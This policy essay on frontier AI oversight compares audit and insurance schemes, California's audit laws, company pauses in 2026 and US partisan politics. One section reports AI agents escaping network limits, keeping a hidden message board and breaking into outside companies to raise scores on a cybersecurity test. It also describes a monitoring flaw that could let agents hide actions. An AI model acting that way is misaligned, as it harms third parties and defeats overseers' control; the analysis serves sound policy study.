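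The small number of leading developers is another difficulty. In the first year of the experiment, 42 audit firms served several hundred plants, so no firm needed to depend on one client. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimated that there are only five to ten American frontier developers. If three regulators shared six of them equally, each would have only two customers and would depend heavily on keeping both. Hadfield mentions that competition requires enough business to support it, and there may not be enough at the frontier.

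### Certification in exchange for protection from lawsuits

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposed a voluntary version of the idea. A government commission would license private bodies that could show technical skill and independence from the industry. A developer could ask one of these bodies to certify that it met the body's safety and security standards, and the body would audit the developer every year. Certification would protect the developer from tort claims for harm that other people caused by misusing its models.

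The protection would not cover a developer that had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or harm from the developer's own use of a model, such as when a system escapes during testing. Civil rights and consumer protection laws would still apply. Ball also suggests milder versions, such as ending full protection at $500 million of property damage, or having courts presume that a certified developer had been careful unless the victim proves otherwise.

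Ball argues for protection by comparing AI with other basic technologies. Someone who loses money to a telephone fraudster cannot sue the telephone company. He argues that intelligence has even more uses than electricity or telephones, so a developer held responsible for every foreseeable misuse would be responsible for almost anything. He adds that only about half of the money from tort cases reaches the victims. The comparison is weaker for a developer that could have prevented the misuse. A telephone company does not usually know what its customers are planning, but an AI developer can train a model to refuse certain requests and watch for attempts to get round the refusal.

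The certifying body could withdraw a developer's protection, and the commission could revoke the body's licence for negligence, such as ignoring violations. Every developer the body had certified would then lose its protection, including those that had done nothing wrong. Ball intends this to discourage developers from all choosing the most lenient body, because one careless developer could expose the rest to lawsuits.

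Whether the threat of revocation would discourage developers from choosing a lenient body depends on how often the commission acted. Suppose a developer saves $30 million a year by choosing a lenient body, and losing that body's protection would cost it $200 million in lawsuits. If the chance of revocation is 5% a year, the expected cost is $10 million, so the developer still chooses the lenient body. The chance would have to exceed 15% before a stricter body became the better choice. The commission might also hesitate to punish several large companies for one company's conduct, especially as the lenient body grew.

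Like the Gujarat system, this plan lets companies choose their checkers. Ball expects the bodies to compete on cost, which implies that developers would also pay them. He would protect their independence in other ways, possibly by limiting how many staff could come from the industry and requiring staff to sell their shares in AI companies. These rules would help, but most auditors in Gujarat reported what a textile plant's owners wanted without needing to own shares in it.

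Failure would also do more harm under this scheme than under one that didn't limit lawsuits. If a lax body certified a merely careless developer, people injured through misuse of the developer's model could lose their claim against the company without getting a real inspection in return. Revoking the certification wouldn't help the victims whose injuries prompted it if revocation applied only to later harm.

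### Insurance

An insurer, unlike an auditor, has to pay when things go wrong. That gives it a reason to inspect its customers, require precautions and refuse the worst risks. But insurance also creates moral hazard, meaning people take less care when someone else will pay for the damage. Trout asks when the insurer's influence outweighs the moral hazard.

An invented example shows how the two interact. An accident that would cause $1 billion of harm has a 2% chance of happening each year. A precaution costing $5 million a year would halve that chance, reducing the expected harm by $10 million a year, so it is worth buying for society. The table shows how much the precaution saves the company each year, before subtracting its cost, if victims always recover whatever the company or its insurer can pay.

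| | Company with over $1 billion of assets | Company with $200 million of assets |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $10 million | $2 million |
| Full insurance at a fixed price | Nothing | Nothing |
| Full insurance that costs less with the precaution | $10 million | $10 million |

Without insurance, the rich company pays for the precaution and the poor one does not, because the poor company cannot lose more than it has. Insurance at a fixed price leads the rich company to skip the precaution too. If the insurer can see which companies take the precaution and charges them less, both take it. Insurance therefore reduces harm only where a company was already taking too little care and the insurer can correct the cause. A shortage of assets is one such cause, and Trout adds founders' overconfidence and competition for customers.

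Insurers have enforced safety codes, audited policyholders and paid for safety research, but they have also charged too little to win business, rewarded box-ticking and encouraged policyholders to hide information. Trout concludes that insurance is most likely to help with catastrophic harm to people who are not a company's customers, because customers already punish a company whose product harms them. Whether insurance helps also depends on which insurer provides it and how much competition that insurer faces.

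For frontier AI, he recommends compulsory insurance for catastrophic risks only, through a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned jointly by the developers it insures. He would not let a developer meet the requirement with an insurer it owned alone. He does not expect such an arrangement to appear without government intervention.

Hadfield and Ball rely on competition among checkers to keep them efficient, whereas Trout would remove that competition so that no developer can shop for a lenient checker. His plan is closer to Gujarat on this point. Developers would still pay, but a developer that disliked its assessment could not hire another checker. The members of a mutual would also have a reason to watch one another, since each would help pay for the others' accidents. They might instead agree to assess everyone leniently, especially if they all wanted to release models quickly.

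The insurer's losses are also capped. If it can pay out at most $20 billion, Trout's rough limit for commercial insurers, a 1% chance of a disaster causing $1 trillion of harm gives it an expected loss of only $200 million. It has no financial reason to spend more than that on preventing the disaster.

| | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | Who can revoke what | How it could become lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
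| Gujarat's old system | The plant | The plant | The state can withdraw an auditor's certificate | Plants hire auditors who report what they want |
| Gujarat's experiment | Random assignment | A central fund | The state can withdraw an auditor's certificate | A plant bribes its auditor |
| Regulatory markets (Hadfield) | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer | The government can revoke a regulator's licence | Developers switch to the least demanding regulator |
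| Voluntary certification (Ball) | The developer, if it takes part | The developer, by implication | The certifier can withdraw protection from a developer, and the government can revoke the certifier's licence | Developers choose the least demanding certifier and are safe from most misuse lawsuits |
| Compulsory mutual insurance (Trout) | The law, by allowing only one insurer | The developers, through premiums | The insurer can refuse cover | The developers who own the insurer excuse one another |

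### California's two laws

In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two laws on independent checks of AI. Newsom's office described them as the country's first standards for third-party AI audits and assessments, according to the journalist Richard Ramos. The advisers Newsom appointed after his 2024 veto had recommended that outsiders check companies' claims.

California's Senate Bill 813, by the Democratic senator Jerry McNerney, creates a framework for "independent verification organizations", which will assess AI systems and models. McNerney's office describes the framework as voluntary. The state's Government Operations Agency will direct it, and the organisations will have to show suitable expertise. The law takes effect in January 2027. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, analysing an earlier version, compared these organisations to "super-auditors" that could judge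 whether a model went beyond the legal minimum. The bill's sponsor was Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he published his proposal. AI safety groups supported the bill, and technology trade associations opposed it.

Assembly Bill 1405, by the Democratic assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, sets up a state register of AI auditors. CIO Dive reports that the bill also sets standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity.

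The register should make it harder for an unqualified firm to sell a worthless audit, and common standards give customers something to compare. But Gujarat's auditors already had certificates, technical degrees and a regulator that could strike them off, and they still misreported, mainly because they needed the plants' business. Assessment under SB 813 is voluntary, so the developers with the most to hide can avoid it altogether. A developer that does volunteer can decline the next assessment, which gives an assessor who wants to return much the same reason to be lenient.

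Voluntary assessments could still matter if customers or insurers began to insist on them, since a developer without one would lose business. They would also give assessors practice before a law made their work compulsory. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028.

California could later use the register to copy Gujarat more closely. The state could charge each large developer a fee, draw an auditor at random from the qualified firms on the register, and pay a second firm to repeat a sample of the tests. New York already plans to charge large developers for the cost of its AI office, so the fee would not be a new idea. Random assignment would be harder, because few firms can test the most advanced models and some of them may already work for the developer or its competitors. Each assigned firm would also need access to valuable secrets, which a developer might reasonably hesitate to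 share with a firm it did not choose. The state could let developers object to an auditor with a conflict of interest or poor security, but not choose the replacement.

### Evaluators inside the company

In the same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, instead promised to give outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, and Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported the direction but thought the details needed work. In 2003, Bill Hibbard had wanted the government to place inspectors in design teams, but under these commitments the companies would invite the evaluators themselves.

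Evaluators who work inside a company have the advantage of seeing more. Hadfield points out that someone who tests a chatbot from outside cannot see how often users ask a dangerous question, which filters affect the answer, or whether the company later changes the model. An embedded evaluator could find out these things and could also see decisions made long before a release, such as which test results the company treats as minor.

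The evaluator risks coming to think like a colleague. Duflo and her co-authors cite psychologists who argue that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Their experiment gives some reason for hope, because auditors became more honest when their incentives changed. But Boeing's certifiers, who were Boeing employees, also had employee-level access, and important test results still did not reach the regulator.

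It would help if evaluators worked for an outside organization whose income the developer did not control. Developers could pay into a common fund, and a separate body could choose the evaluators, move them between companies every year or two, and send a second team to repeat some of their work. A revised version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would have the government assign evaluators. If each company selects and pays its own evaluator, it can replace a difficult one when the contract ends, and the public may never learn why.

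The promises of September 2026 also leave evaluators with little power. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that at most AI companies an outsider can ask questions, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything. They want companies to begin by publishing who can stop a model, when that power took effect and whether anyone has used or tested it. They consider the number of stops a poor measure of success, and the number of decisions changed after an objection a better one. Later, a contract could give an outsider the power to stop a release, and a law could make the arrangement binding. They point to banking, where supervision began as an agreement among the banks and later became law.

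Until then, an embedded evaluator who finds a serious problem but can't persuade the company must rely on the public or the state. Gujarat's board could cut off a plant's electricity. California's attorney general can ask a court for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but only if the problem violates SB 53.

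## 2026: What the companies did when their systems caused harm

In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other organisations' computers. No American law required either company to stop training models afterwards. Their response is therefore a test of self-restraint, though an imperfect one, because governments had already begun to step in.

### Anthropic rewrites its promise

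Anthropic's original safety framework, the 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, committed the company to pause if its models were about to reach a dangerous level of ability before it had adequate safeguards, as GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped that commitment. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company does not commit to following those recommendations on its own.

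Anthropic (2026) said its tests were less conclusive than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before the studies finished. The company also said that the federal government had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that a single company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards on its own. It cited a report by the research institute RAND, which judged that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

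Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) mainly argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the careless developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Anthropic gave up the promise while acknowledging that this situation "has not yet arisen".

The argument depends on how much a careful company influences the others, which nobody has measured. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful company has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless one has a 5% chance. If both continue, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 5.95%. If the careful company pauses, the chance falls to 5%, unless its absence makes the careless one more dangerous, for example because the careful company no longer publishes safety research. Pausing increases the overall risk only if the careless company's risk rises above 5.95%. If the careful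 company's own risk were only 0.1%, a rise of 0.1 percentage points in the careless company's risk would be enough.

Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in some situations. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses that lead. If all its leading competitors have strong safeguards, it will wait until its own safeguards match theirs. It makes no such promise for a close race against a careless rival, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest.

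Anthropic added some duties in exchange. It will publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. It will also set public safety goals and grade itself on them, but it does not regard them as "hard commitments". Its board can change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company had issued four more versions by July. California's SB 53, which had been in force for less than two months, would not have prevented the rewrite, because it only requires a company to publish and explain such a change.

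Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, had resigned two weeks before the rewrite. He wrote in an open letter that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", both in himself and in the company. He did not name a particular decision, so the letter is not evidence about the policy.

Anthropic did keep another limit under pressure, refusing to let the US military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk". TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand people at Google and OpenAI urged their employers to resist the same pressure. The state was punishing a company for restraint, which supports the libertarian warning about giving government more power over AI.

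### Agents in other people's computers

Between May and July, agents in OpenAI's internal training and testing bypassed the limits on their network access. They communicated between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, and compromised parts of both OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rosenbacke and colleagues take this account from a scientific panel set up by the United Nations, which found that no human had directed the individual steps. When OpenAI wiped the agents' message board, they built another within days of the tests restarting. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted about 700 agents in the attack on Hugging Face.

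On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to raise their scores on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's engineers had noticed some of the related traffic in May but did not understand it until an audit in July. The delay looks more like a failure to understand the traffic than a cover-up.

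After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests, which it might not have done otherwise. It found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. It disclosed the first three on 30 July, although the tests involved went back to April.

The break-ins injured nobody and did little economic damage. It is unclear whether SB 53 required either company to report them, because the law defines a serious incident mostly by death or injury. The known cases were only a small part of the total. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

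### What employees asked for

On 28 July employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatures on the first day, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 a few days later. The signatories worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several smaller companies. They included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

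In an open letter, employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in 6abc's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). That headline overstates their request, which was for the means to slow down if it ever became necessary, as Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. OpenAI endorsed the letter in a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

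The letter had a hundred times as many signatures as the 2024 letter in which employees asked for a right to warn, but signing was less risky for employees when their bosses had signed too, and the letter committed no company to anything. It is still strong evidence that many people building these systems did not think their companies could manage the pace alone.

Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September, saying that the companies were racing towards self-improving AI and "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests whether its safety methods work, stayed at the company. His personal estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade was above 10%, and he said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligent AI safe.

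### What the companies stopped

Developers first pretrain a model on vast amounts of text and other data. They then improve it by reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. The table lists the main work that OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or postponed.

| Company and dates | What it stopped or postponed | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release; its largest planned run waited until 28 August | The Hugging Face break-in |
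| Anthropic, announced 31 August | Outside cybersecurity tests, and riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks | The summer's break-ins |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | A model in training reached the internet |
| OpenAI, reported 28 September | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |
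| Anthropic, November to at least January 2027 | Pretraining of its next model | No incident, according to Amodei |

OpenAI also moved staff and computing power to safety work in August, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, and Reuters relayed it. As far as is publicly known, the companies made all five decisions without an order from a court or agency.

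According to ARI, in June the Trump administration effectively restricted the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. ARI calls this a licensing scheme in practice. It had no published rules, so a company could not know in advance what would satisfy officials.

During its September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its own research systems. They found previously unknown software flaws and ways to reach the internet. OpenAI said in a statement quoted by The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* that agents could not "trivially exploit" any of the routes while hiding from its monitors. So in eleven days OpenAI found and fixed weaknesses that had been present during its earlier training.

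OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to restart, and announced the restart three weeks later, on 23 October. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, reported on a trial review from earlier in the year. They had found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the fixes.

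### The call to slow down

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they make AI more capable. One reason he gave was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like the one at OpenAI, but more capable, could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

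Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He argued that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed embedded evaluators, common limits agreed by companies and governments in democracies, and eventually an understanding with countries such as China. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Amodei noted that some agreements between competitors would be legally difficult without government support.

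Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself. Elon Musk thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would do little to prevent break-ins like the summer's, which happened during training and testing. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomed Amodei's warning about commercial pressure but objected to letting the industry police itself, especially under the guidance of a company that was winning the race.

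On 29 September President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI signed while its most capable models were still paused. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. The auditor is an improvement on the White House commitments of 2023, which had no way to check whether companies kept them.

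Two months later, Amodei (2026) called for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would have to assess a new frontier model's risks when they began training it or using it internally, and again before release. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test it and could block it. Every frontier developer would have to accept embedded evaluators. For 60 to 90 days, companies could not use a much more capable model to help build its successors, except in safety work. Officials could stop a company whose safeguards had not kept up with its models' abilities. Smaller companies would be exempt, states could adopt stricter rules, and developers would remain liable for harm.

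According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei argued that self-regulation is not enough because one company that ignores the rules could endanger the public. The same article describes Anthropic's measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. They include the delay in pretraining, the transfer of dozens of technical staff to safety and security, with more than 100 to follow, and a waiting period like the one Amodei wants in law. Anthropic's waiting period lasts only 14 days (Parekh, 2026). The difference between the two periods may show how much longer a company would wait if its rivals had to wait too, though it is also normal to start a trial with a short period.

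Some critics thought the plan too weak. thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* argued that by competing at the front to set a good example, Anthropic also pushes others to race towards superintelligence. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, had the opposite worry, that Amodei offers no way to control the officials who could shut a model down, and that established companies would shape the rules and keep others out (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office*, 2026).

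### The price of waiting

The companies had a lot to lose by stopping. OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from just over $20 billion in 2025 to more than $40 billion by August 2026. Reuters, citing one source, reported that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic agreed to buy up to $517 billion of computing power in the eleven months to August, much of it under multi-year commitments. Anthropic needs its revenue to keep growing to pay bills of that size.

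Both companies were also seeking money from investors. By the end of September OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and was already preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Anthropic had sold them at $83 each. On 30 November, the day it revealed its delay, they rose about 8% in early trading, to $98.85, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh. Investors did not obviously object to the delay, though a single morning's trading is weak evidence.

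Axios compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. The table gives invented profits, in billions of dollars, for one of two similar companies.

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | 6 | 1 |
| Company continues | 8 | 4 |

The company earns $2 billion more by continuing than by pausing if its rival pauses, and $3 billion more if its rival continues. Both therefore continue and earn $4 billion each, although each would earn $6 billion if both paused. A fine of more than $3 billion for continuing would make pausing the better choice whatever the rival did, but California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

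A recent accident can have the same effect as a fine. If a company expects that continuing would lead to another break-in and cost it $4 billion in lawsuits and lost customers, it will pause even without a law. OpenAI paused just after its agents escaped, when it had most reason to fear another escape, so its pauses are weak evidence of what it would do in a calmer year. Anthropic's winter delay is better evidence of restraint, since no incident prompted it and at least one large rival kept going. Freedom Bunker counts four frontier models that Google released between mid-October and 18 November.

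### Whether the year makes the case for special law

An opponent of special governance can argue that the companies did what a regulator would have wanted, and faster than a regulator would have. They stopped expensive work within weeks or days of finding a problem, and OpenAI gave up a planned release. Jade Leung predicted roughly this when she argued that companies should lead.

But most of the pauses came after a system had already escaped, and those that have ended lasted only days or weeks. The companies were also under government pressure from the June restrictions and the new state laws. If they paused partly to avoid harsher rules, as Leung expected, they might stop restraining themselves once that threat was removed. Opponents of special governance must also explain why Amodei, whose company went furthest on its own, says that voluntary action is not enough.

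A supporter of binding rules can point out that Anthropic weakened its promise because of competition, that both companies learned of break-ins months after they began, and that the industry's own leaders asked for common limits. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2025 survey of 272 experts. They put the chance that competitive pressure would lead to a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion of damage, at 16.6% if companies and governments carried on as usual. With practical precautions, they put it at no more than 10%. These figures are opinions rather than measured frequencies, but they suggest that the experts thought the pressure could be reduced.

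Supporters also have awkward facts to explain. In November Anthropic delayed a model without waiting for its rivals, although it had refused in February to commit to doing so. The break-ins were discovered slowly partly because people failed to understand what was happening, and a legal deadline for reporting an incident does not help until someone recognises the incident. The leaders' request for regulation may also serve their own interests. Andreessen would call some of them bootleggers, since companies that can afford embedded evaluators and months of testing may welcome rules that newcomers cannot meet. Amodei's exemption for smaller companies answers part of this objection, but a newcomer would lose the exemption as soon as it caught up.

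Nobody can observe what would have happened in 2026 under binding rules. The rules might have led OpenAI to investigate the strange traffic in May, or they might have occupied its security staff with paperwork without preventing the agents' escape. King and Lenox could compare chemical companies that had joined a voluntary code with others that had not. A similar comparison is harder for frontier AI developers because there are only a few and they watch one another closely. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had made an announcement, so a difference between the two would not show how either would have behaved alone. Developers also sell much the same models in Europe, where the law is stricter, and in the United States, so the effects of the two legal systems are hard to separate.

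More evidence about self-restraint should come in January 2027. Anthropic has said it will postpone pretraining again if its safeguards are not ready, and it will make that decision as a listed company, with Google's newest models already on sale.

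## 2023 to December 2026: How left and right divided

In 2023 American politicians had not yet split by party over AI. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that safety was then a priority for many policymakers and that OpenAI itself favoured licences for powerful models. That September two senators, Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican from the populist right, proposed an independent body to license the companies that build the most advanced models. They also wanted people harmed by AI to be able to sue without Section 230, the law that protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post, blocking them.

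More proposals of this kind followed. In December 2024, U.S. senators of both parties introduced a bill that would have created an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, advanced chips and cloud computing. In 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal proposed that the Department of Energy test any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Biometric Update, the tests would have checked for signs of loss of control, scheming and threats to infrastructure, among other things. Congress passed none of these bills. By 2025, it was mainly arguing about whether to stop the states from regulating AI.

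### Whether the states may act

Federal law can override state law, which lawyers call preemption. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have blocked most state regulation of AI for ten years. It passed by 215 votes to 214, with only Republicans in favour. But the bill was mainly about taxes and spending, and Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said afterwards that she had not known about the AI provision and would have voted against the bill if she had.

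In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas tied the freeze to federal money for broadband. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, where a state law protects musicians from AI copies of their voices, negotiated a shorter freeze with him and then turned against it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it.

The senators agreed less than the count suggests. Cruz voted to remove his own proposal once it was clear it would fail, and senators who voted to let states act did not necessarily want them to pass any particular law. Still, Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats, so the freeze failed because they were divided.

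Republican leaders tried again to pass preemption, this time in that year's defence bill, but failed. In December President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department team to sue states over their AI laws. It also told the Commerce Department to withhold part of a $42.5 billion broadband programme from states with laws it considered onerous, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The technology industry welcomed the order, but Democrats and some Trump supporters opposed it, and attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected to the administration's plans. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, and by June 2026 the effort had stalled in the courts.

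In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework for laws to protect children, stop electricity costs from surging, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach Americans to use AI, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). None of these aims concerns the catastrophic risks that California's SB 53 addresses. The administration also wanted federal rules to override state rules.

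Democrats governed all three states that passed frontier AI laws. But the New York Senate passed the RAISE Act by 58 votes to 1 in June 2025, before the governor had it weakened. Democrats held 41 of the 63 seats, so at least 17 of the 22 Republicans must have voted for it. The Assembly vote was 119 to 22.

Republican states legislated too, mostly about how people use AI. The Texas bill that Ball and Ramakrishnan criticised for its breadth came from a Republican, Giovanni Capriglione, and his narrower replacement bill became law in June 2025. It forbids, among other things, building AI systems to encourage self-harm. In WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies, which promotes marriage and family life, credits Texas, Florida and Utah with holding technology companies to account while Congress did little.

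### The government takes a model off the market

The administration's policy changed after April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model, which was unusually good at finding flaws in software. Bullock notes in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that officials had spent months dismissing the national security risks of AI. In early June Trump signed an order that let the government examine the most advanced models for up to a month before their release, if the developers agreed.

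Ten days later the government imposed compulsory limits on two Anthropic models. The company had released Fable 5, a restricted version of Mythos 5, on Tuesday 9 June. An Axios source quoted in Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* said that officials telephoned Anthropic at 1 p.m. that Friday and told it to withdraw both models, citing a threat to national security that they did not explain. The source added that the government had already tested Fable 5 and approved its release. At 5.21 p.m. the Commerce Department sent a letter banning all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, from using either model. Anthropic said it could comply only by switching both models off for all its customers.

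The evidence for the order is good, because Anthropic published its account the same day and disabled the models. The reasons are less certain, since the government's side came from unnamed officials. Anthropic believed that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards and use the model for hacking. The company considered the weakness narrow, and said other public models could give hackers the same help. A senior official told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" in dealing with vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Another official told Axios that Fable had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within weeks.

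Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the administration created the worst kind of licensing system, because it acted after the release and without agreed thresholds. It suggests that the motive may have been the government's quarrel with Anthropic over military uses of its models. The letter relied on existing export-control law, which Congress did not write to decide which models Americans may use. It therefore shows how much power a government can have over an AI developer even if the legislature passes no AI law.

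A Republican administration that opposed licensing had stopped an Anthropic model. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", as quoted in Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns*.

### A draft with opponents in both parties

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June 2026, a week before Anthropic received its letter. The draft covered developers that had trained a frontier model and had more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each developer would have to publish a safety framework and, every six months, hire a licensed auditor with full access to the developer's records, staff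 and systems. A Commerce Department office would oversee the scheme with a budget of $300 million over three years.

The draft set fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, while California's limit is $1 million per violation. Under the draft, a company that ignored its framework for 30 days to avoid losing $50 million in sales could owe $30 million for one continuing violation. It would still save $20 million, compared with $49 million under California's law.

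In exchange, the draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models. States could still have regulated the use of AI and applied their general laws. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Trahan's office said the draft would displace a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on marking AI-made content. The federal government would also have taken over regulating what the three states' frontier laws cover.

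Trahan said the draft would address AI's dangers "without smothering American innovation". Other Democrats objected the day it appeared. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reports that a group of House Democrats preparing the party's AI policy, led by Ted Lieu, Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer, said they could not support the draft. The AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, and the American Civil Liberties Union also opposed overriding the states. Two technology trade associations supported the draft, according to Hendrix's *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026).

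Republicans were also divided. Steve Scalise, their leader in the House, wanted to override "bad local policies" but preferred to leave the bill to a committee rather than to Obernolte. Chip Roy, a conservative from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Roy therefore opposed the same clause as the unions, though he is not their ally on economic policy.

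In July Obernolte and Trahan put the safety provisions into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party. The bill addressed one of the main criticisms of the state laws, that they let a company adopt a weak safety plan as long as the company follows it. Under the bill, licensed private organisations would judge whether the largest developers' plans were adequate. King, of the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, called it the most promising proposal so far because it did not fix technical standards in law. This approach meets Hayek's objection by leaving the details to people who can keep up with them.

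The bill also defined a serious incident more broadly than the states do. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model would count even if nobody was hurt. The bill would still have stopped states from adding duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected to this and criticized the bill for giving whistle-blowers nowhere to report a violation.

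### September and the election

After the summer's break-ins and Amodei's call to slow down, the two parties' leaders in the House disagreed on how to respond. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker, said that AI had to be safe but that companies could choose to slow down on their own. He ruled out a moratorium because he thought the United States would lose its lead over China. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, called for "decisive congressional action immediately". The same week, Steve Bannon, an adviser to Trump, and Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator from Vermont, each said at an event in Washington that the government should restrict the technology.

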